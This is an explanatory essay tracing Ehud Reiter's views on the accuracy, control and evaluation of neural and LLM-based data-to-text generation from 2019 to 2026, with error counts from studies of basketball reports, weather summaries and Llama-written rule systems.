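The training data may also have caused some of the errors. One reader of the 2019 post pointed out that researchers had collected the basketball reports from the web without filtering them, so the reports contained information that wasn't in the data. A network trained on such pairs learns to add information that isn't in its input. Thomson agreed in a 2020 study of the gaps between the basketball data and the training texts, in which he, Zhao and Sripada called it "unfair" to expect high-quality output from a system under those conditions. Reiter and Thomson's count shows how many errors the systems made, but not how many came from their design rather than the training data.

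### How accurate is accurate enough?

Reiter said neural systems made too many errors, and he described the accuracy they needed in more than one way. In *Is GPT3 Useful for NLG?* (August 2020), where he doubted that OpenAI's new model would transform the field, he wrote that nobody would use a data-to-text system that couldn't guarantee 99.99% accuracy. In September 2021, he wrote on Arria's blog that hallucinations would have to fall by at least a factor of 100 before Arria would consider using neural generation. A hundredfold reduction from 20 errors per report would leave one error in every five reports.

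These demands are very different, and the size of the gap depends on what the 99.99% refers to, which Reiter didn't say. The table shows what the figure would mean for 289-word reports under two readings, along with the limits that Thomson and Reiter suggested.

| Standard | Errors per report | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published sports story, upper limit | 1 | 20-fold |
| Arria would consider it | 0.2 | 100-fold |
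| Published sports story, better target | 0.1 | 200-fold |
| 99.99% of words correct | 0.03 | about 700-fold |
| Medical report, upper limit | 0.001 | 20,000-fold |
| 99.99% of reports free of errors | 0.0001 | 200,000-fold |

The two statements are technically compatible, because Arria would only start to consider the technology after the hundredfold drop. But a system could reach that point and still make 2,000 times as many errors as the strictest reading of 99.99% allows. Reiter gave no evidence for either figure. In 2019 he had suggested that a client would not use a system that made substantially more mistakes than a human writer, which is a standard people could measure. Thomson and Reiter hoped to annotate human-written reports as well, but in 2020 they had no human error count to compare with their 20.

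At 20 errors per report, the choice of threshold made no practical difference. The errors were also hard to spot, since "scored 8 points" looks as plausible as "scored 12 points". Reiter thought this explained why neural networks had done so much better in translation, where systems mostly hallucinated on material unlike their training texts and often produced obvious nonsense when they did.

### Control

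Reiter also objected that neural systems limited users' control, a problem that greater accuracy would not have solved. In *ML is Used More if it Does Not Limit Control* (August 2019), he wrote that Arria's clients wanted to customize, configure and control their systems. They were happy to let a trained model choose between "a" and "an", but they wanted to decide the content and terminology themselves. Arria advertised this kind of control on its home page, so Reiter was also describing his company's selling point.

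In *NLG Systems Must be Customisable* (February 2021), Reiter gave the example of a program that writes short news stories about companies. If a journalist wanted each story to mention whether the company's industry is vulnerable to Covid, a developer could add a list of vulnerable industries and a sentence to go with it to a rule-based system. Reiter didn't "have a clue" how to attempt this with an end-to-end network. Perhaps someone could add the new content to the training texts, but that might be an enormous amount of work.

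Reiter had a real case from December 2019, when the BBC used Arria's software to report the UK general election. He explains in *Election results* that the BBC needed 689 constituency stories within a few hours, on the busiest news night of the year. The BBC had never published such stories, so there was nothing to train a network on. Each story gave the winner, the majority, the turnout and the candidates who had lost their deposits, and a person checked it before publication. BBC journalists also wanted the system to follow their own view of good practice, not "machine learning magic". Arria's account likewise describes BBC News staff working closely with journalists to learn how they think.

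But rules alone don't give users this control. Forecasters using FoG, the early rule-based forecast generator, could edit a finished forecast but had to ask the developers for any change to the software. Reiter believed this was partly why FoG fell out of use after three or four years, and that the same thing happened to a machine-learning system for financial news at Thomson Reuters. He had seen tools meant to let non-developers change the rules, but didn't think any had worked well.

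In 2021 someone at a workshop asked Reiter whether neural NLG was usable in real applications. He said that hallucination generally made it unusable, with a few exceptions. In *INLG: What real-world NLG users want*, a post from that September, he called this answer "too narrow" after hearing four practitioners at the INLG conference discuss their customers.

The practitioners had told the audience that customers quickly lose trust in a system that makes mistakes, that some ask to see every text it could produce, and that they want to adjust the wording themselves. Reiter added that these problems affected rule-based systems too.

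### Facebook's system

By the end of 2020, Reiter was worried about how enthusiasm for end-to-end networks was affecting young researchers. In *Academic NLG should not fixate on end-to-end neural*, he describes a PhD student working on a healthcare problem with little training data and serious safety risks. Reiter doubted that an end-to-end network would work, but the student felt he had to use one because the conferences where he needed to publish seemed to accept nothing else.

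Reiter was unimpressed with the results of end-to-end methods so far, though he didn't want people to stop working on them. He had just read a paper whose author was proud that half of the system's sentences were accurate. He thought no such system could yet write acceptable texts longer than 10 to 20 words. He still recommended using machine learning only for parts of the job, such as choosing which facts to report, where a bad choice among true facts might make the text dull but wouldn't make it inaccurate.

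Later that month, Reiter praised an end-to-end system from Facebook that answered questions about the weather, the time, alarms and reminders. Arun, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, describe how it guarded against errors:

1. The input is a tree of labeled facts. For a weekend forecast, one branch might hold "Saturday" and "sun", another "Sunday" and "rain", under a label marking the contrast between them.
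2. The network writes the answer with the same kinds of label around its words.
3. A program compares the labels in the answer with those in the input, allowing some changes of order.
4. If they don't match, the system discards the answer and uses a template.

In Arun and colleagues' experience, every answer that failed this check was wrong, but some that passed were also unacceptable. Reiter thought the check would catch wrong names and numbers and some wrong words, but not misleading context. Because it compares labels, it might also miss a wrong number under the right label.

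Reiter wrote that the paper showed end-to-end neural NLG "can work in real settings". He liked that the team had built a separate model for each type of question, had linguists verify the training answers, and cared about speed and maintenance. The sample answers were about 10 to 20 words long, within the limit he had just set. He didn't think the approach would work in his own fields, where occasional errors were less acceptable. He took "production-ready" to mean that Facebook had not necessarily deployed the system, but a commenter corrected him, saying that similar models were already in production.

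## How did his view change with GPT-3, ChatGPT and later models?

In 2020 Reiter expected little from OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model (LLM). LLMs are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text that perform many tasks from a written prompt. By 2026 he accepted that LLMs usually wrote better texts than rule-based systems, but he still thought they made too many mistakes for work in which a mistake could hurt someone.

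### GPT-3 from a distance

In June 2020 Reiter, then Arria's chief scientist, compared OpenAI's GPT models with Arria's software in a post for the company, *OpenAI GPT System* (2020). He gave GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, one sentence saying that COVID-19 deaths had been falling for two months. GPT-2 continued by writing that 100 deaths had been "reported for December", when there had been none, and that 21 of the reported deaths had turned out to be cancer. For comparison, Reiter included an accurate Arria summary of New York's case numbers.

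The comparison was lopsided because Arria's software had the New York figures and GPT-2 had none. Reiter explained that GPT systems, at least in their basic form, ignored numeric data and only extended a piece of text. But a user can put the data into that text, as Reiter did with ChatGPT in 2023.

Reiter had no access to GPT-3 when he wrote about it that August, and he called his comments speculative. He thought it unfit for data-to-text on its own, because it hallucinated like every other end-to-end neural system, but he thought it might suggest alternative wordings to people who write rules and templates. Advertising looked like the most promising use to him, since people expect advertisements to be memorable and well written but don't expect them to be accurate. He was less hopeful about computer game characters, because a character might name one birthplace today and another tomorrow.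 He saw no business case for fiction, which millions of people already write for free. He said he would be "very surprised" if GPT-3 had a transformational impact on NLG.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A month later Reiter, in *chatGPT*, listed four problems that had disappointed him in neural data-to-text systems over the previous five years:

- Their texts were poor in accuracy and content, except for very simple texts that templates could produce anyway.
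- They needed thousands of training examples, and most of his projects had fewer than ten.
- They did badly at texts of several paragraphs about complex data.
- They were fragile. When he made even small changes to suit his own data, the quality collapsed.

He saw major progress on all of these except accuracy. Few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few examples in the prompt, had reduced the need for training data. This technique came out of work on GPT-3, so the model he had expected little from in 2020 had already eased one of his main complaints, though his post that August didn't mention the technique. ChatGPT also seemed able to explain complex information over several paragraphs, and it handled a far wider range of requests than any other neural generator he had seen.

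Reiter called accuracy a "huge unsolved problem" and said a solution, if one was possible, would revolutionize data-to-text. A reader described a rheumatologist who had used ChatGPT to write a letter to insurance companies. The letter looked great but cited scientific articles that ChatGPT had made up. Reiter replied that such errors would limit commercial success, at least in the short term.

*Can ChatGPT do Data-to-Text?* (Reiter, 2023) describes tests he ran in January 2023 at three levels of difficulty. He first made up a day of wind, rain and temperature readings. ChatGPT summarized them reasonably well but added that it appeared to be a sunny day, though the data didn't cover cloud. He then gave it a real hourly forecast for Aberdeen from the Met Office, the UK's weather service. ChatGPT got the temperature range wrong, invented a wind direction called "NWAL", and in another version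 wrote that the "feels like" temperature ranged from -2 degrees to -2 degrees. Finally, it rejected the statistics of one basketball game, about 30 kilobytes, as too large, though Reiter had worked on systems with inputs a thousand times that size.

Reiter said this was an informal test with a very simple prompt, and a better prompt might have produced better results. But ChatGPT had struggled with data he considered only moderately complex, which undercut part of what he had conceded a few weeks earlier. He suggested using ChatGPT inside a design like Facebook's, where other software chose the content and a checker could reject the network's answer.

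In February he called accuracy "the biggest barrier towards using the technology". *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (2023), the post in which he said this, introduced a journal paper on the error-marking method that had found about 20 mistakes per basketball report. By then, Reiter and his colleagues had a human baseline because they had also applied the method to sports stories written by people. These stories had far fewer errors than the computer-written ones, but the number still surprised them.

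By June, after discussions with researchers and companies, Reiter could say how well LLMs handled each of the five stages of his old pipeline. In *LLMs and Data-to-text* (Reiter, 2023), he wrote that they were very good at microplanning and surface realization, the two stages that settle the wording, at least on academic tests. They were weaker at document planning and poor at the first two stages, which find patterns in the data and work out what they mean. Everyone he had talked to recently recommended doing the analysis in separate software and giving the results to the LLM. He was now willing to let an LLM do all of the wording, whereas trained models in his 2017 hybrid had made only particular choices inside a rule-based program.

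Reiter also warned of practical problems. GPT-4 could cost 10 cents or more per response and take five to ten seconds. At 10 cents each, the BBC's 689 election stories would have cost about $70, so price mattered mainly for much larger volumes. Some developers had to prove to a regulator that their system was safe, which was hard with a network nobody could inspect. Control had become a smaller problem, because a user could now ask for a new kind of content in the prompt. In 2021 he had no idea how to make an end-to-end network add it. But he warned that getting a company's preferred language through prompts was "not always straightforward".

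### How the forecasts turned out

In December 2022 Reiter did not expect ChatGPT to have a huge commercial impact in the next few years. He thought the most likely exceptions were coding and writing assistants, but expected the uptake of coding tools to be limited until people knew where they worked best and had resolved the legal disputes over their training data. He was skeptical about using ChatGPT for search because, although Google can block a malicious website, he didn't think anyone could remove one from a trained model.

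The main forecast was wrong. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Reiter picked the right exceptions but underestimated how far coding tools would spread. *People dont understand how LLMs can help them* (Reiter, 2025) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people used its model, Claude. Software development was by far the most common use, and writing and editing came second. Preparing legal documents made up 0.04% of conversations. The study covered only one company's users, but Reiter said the pattern matched what he saw among people he knew. In the same post, he tells a student who couldn't find information about an obscure software library to try asking GPT, which weakens his doubts about search.

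His 2020 forecast about GPT-3 also held up poorly. It was strictly about one model, which newer ones soon replaced, but his main reason was that GPT-3 hallucinated like all end-to-end neural systems, and its successors transformed NLG while still hallucinating. Reiter had judged the technology by the needs of doctors, engineers and financial analysts, but many other people had uses for text that they could check themselves or that didn't have to be exactly right.

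He was more accurate about his own industry. In *Navigating the text generation revolution*, Dale (2023) looked at how ten established data-to-text companies, including Arria, had responded to ChatGPT. None had ignored it, and nearly all had embraced it to some degree. Yseop, which automates reports for drug companies, had just announced a product built on LLMs. United Robots, which supplies local news stories without human involvement, was exploring LLMs for parts of the work but had ruled them out for writing individual stories because the facts had to be right. In *The latest/trendiest tech isnt always appropriate* (August 2024), Reiter reported that he knew of companies that had tried LLMs for data-to-text and gone back to older methods. He didn't name them or say how many there were.

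### Fluent but not trustworthy

In early 2024 Reiter told the students on his NLG course that LLMs wrote fluent texts whose content could not be trusted. He later realized that he had said much the same about neural generators five years before. He accepted that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the typical academic system of 2019 (Reiter 2024, *In 2019 LM output was fluent but not trustworthy*). He suspected that most of the improvement came from hundreds of professional developers who cared about content, whereas one PhD student had often built an older system in a few months, but he had no data on this. Because mistakes still occurred, he thought people had to check the output when accuracy mattered. He also wondered whether the limitation was fundamental, since predicting the next word might be a poor way to produce accurate text reliably.

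There is some evidence that next-word prediction leads to odd errors. In *What LLMs cannot do* (2023), Reiter described an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 was much better at counting a string of 30 letters than one of 29, apparently because the number 30 is more common on the internet. But the fact that his own description hadn't changed in five years is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because a system could improve from 20 errors per page to one every hundred pages and still be called "not trustworthy".

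By August 2024 he was more cautious and wrote that it was too soon for strong claims about what LLMs could do in data-to-text. He was more certain about LSTMs, the networks behind many neural generators of the late 2010s, and said he had never seen a purely LSTM-based data-to-text system that was anywhere near useful. He thought better of the models that replaced them around 2020, such as BART, which developers adapt to a task by further training. He knew of several production-quality systems built with BART, but they took a lot of engineering, and he still thought rules or a hybrid were the better way to build most data-to-text systems.

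His 2024 book makes a smaller claim for rules, calling them the best way to build "some" applications. Reiter (2025) describes these applications in *Key messages from my NLG book*. He wrote that many real systems still used rules, especially where safety was at stake, and sometimes combined them with LLMs. In these combined systems, rules produced the core content, which had to be correct and testable, and an LLM then improved the text or added less critical information. He also wrote that neural methods had inherent problems that the next version of GPT wouldn't fix, such as auditability and the loss of quality when the world no longer resembles the training data.

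Reiter also changed his mind about evaluation. In 2019 he wanted experts to check texts and distrusted cheaper methods. By June 2024 he suspected that evaluations by LLMs might be more meaningful than the usual ratings from crowdworkers or students, though he still valued evaluations in which people marked individual errors or measured a system's effect in use.

His idea of what counts as an error also became more complicated. In 2018 he had defined hallucination as text that was untrue or not in the input. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025), he includes any statement that leads the reader to believe something false, even if it is literally true. He also objects to treating all hallucinations alike. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, while the same mistake about the patient's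 wife probably does no harm. A system with more hallucinations can therefore be the better one if fewer of them are damaging. This refinement is sensible, but it makes his 2020 demand for 99.99% accuracy hard to interpret, because a single percentage counts harmful and harmless mistakes equally.

### Error counts from newer models

Two recent studies measure how LLMs do at data-to-text, although both use models well behind the best of late 2026. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, compared three ways of turning a few facts, such as Mozart's birthplace and birth year, into a short text. They prompted Llama 3 70B, an LLM from Meta, to write the text directly. They trained BART on examples. And they had Llama write a rule-based system, as follows:

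1. Llama sees a set of facts and a reference text, and writes a short piece of Python code to produce that text.
2. A program runs the code and compares the result with the reference text.
3. If the code fails or the result is too different, Llama gets the error back and tries again.
4. Code that passes joins a list of rules, and the finished system runs without Llama.

Five specialists then checked 75 texts from each system without knowing which system had written them.

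| | Llama, prompted | BART, trained | Rules written by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with a major hallucination | 7% | 33% | 13% |
| Texts with a minor hallucination | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| Texts with an omission | 7% | 19% | 8% |
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Time for the full test set | 6,360 s | 249 s | 3 s |

The prompted LLM made far fewer serious errors than BART, so the newer technology did improve accuracy here. BLEU scored BART higher, which supports Reiter's old complaint about the metric. The rules produced more major hallucinations than the prompted LLM, but the gap is about five texts out of 75, and only one person checked each text. The rules hallucinated because Llama had written them, sometimes from examples it had also made up, and some of the code was wrong.

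People could, however, repair the rules, which is the advantage Reiter always claimed for them. Warczyński and colleagues gave a programmer five of the hallucinated texts, and the programmer corrected the code for each in an average of three minutes. The method also goes well beyond Reiter's 2020 suggestion that GPT-3 might help people write rules. Llama produced 3,408 rules in under seven hours, which weakens one of the main objections to rules, the time they take to write.

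These inputs were short and clean. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent used harder ones in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026): weather forecasts, ice hockey games, phone specifications, encyclopedia facts and health charts, some of them thousands of words long. Kasner and Dušek had tested three small open LLMs on this collection in 2024, and between 76% and 86% of the generated texts contained at least one error. The texts were generally fluent, so Reiter's description fitted these models well.

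Song and colleagues wanted to reduce such errors without human-written examples for these five subjects. They trained a large model on about 40,000 sets of facts with human-written descriptions from another collection, then used it to describe real inputs from the five subjects and altered versions of them. They trained a much smaller model on the results. Two LLMs, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the errors, and people checked their judgments. On all five subjects, the small model made fewer errors than same-sized models that were only prompted or were trained on other data, and this wasn't because its descriptions contained less information. On two subjects it also made fewer errors than a much larger model. As with the restaurant descriptions, better training data made an end-to-end system more accurate. The method also partly addresses Reiter's complaint that such systems need thousands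 of paired examples, because a model can now write the examples for a new subject.

### Worst cases

In June 2026 Reiter looked back over his field at RetroEval, a symposium on his work on evaluation. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) says that LLMs usually produce better texts than rule-based systems or LSTMs, and can sometimes match or beat human writing. This gave him another objection to BLEU and similar scores, since comparing a text with a human-written one makes little sense if the human text may be worse.

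Reiter continued to make the argument about worst cases that he had been making since 2016. If a medical LLM gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time, he wrote, "this is not acceptable". This objection is narrower than his 2020 demand, which covered every error in every report, because it concerns harm in medicine. He still didn't say what rate would be acceptable.

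Ordinary tests are bad at finding failures this rare. At a rate of one in a thousand, a test of 100 texts would contain no harmful output about nine times in ten. In 2017 Reiter had asked how to measure a neural system's worst-case performance. In 2026 he answered that evaluators have to search for failures in unusual cases and under deliberate attack, and monitor systems after release. He also wanted more tests with real users. He cited a 2026 experiment in which LLMs handled medical scenarios well when they received them directly or talked to a simulated patient, but did much worse with real people, who often gave confused explanations.
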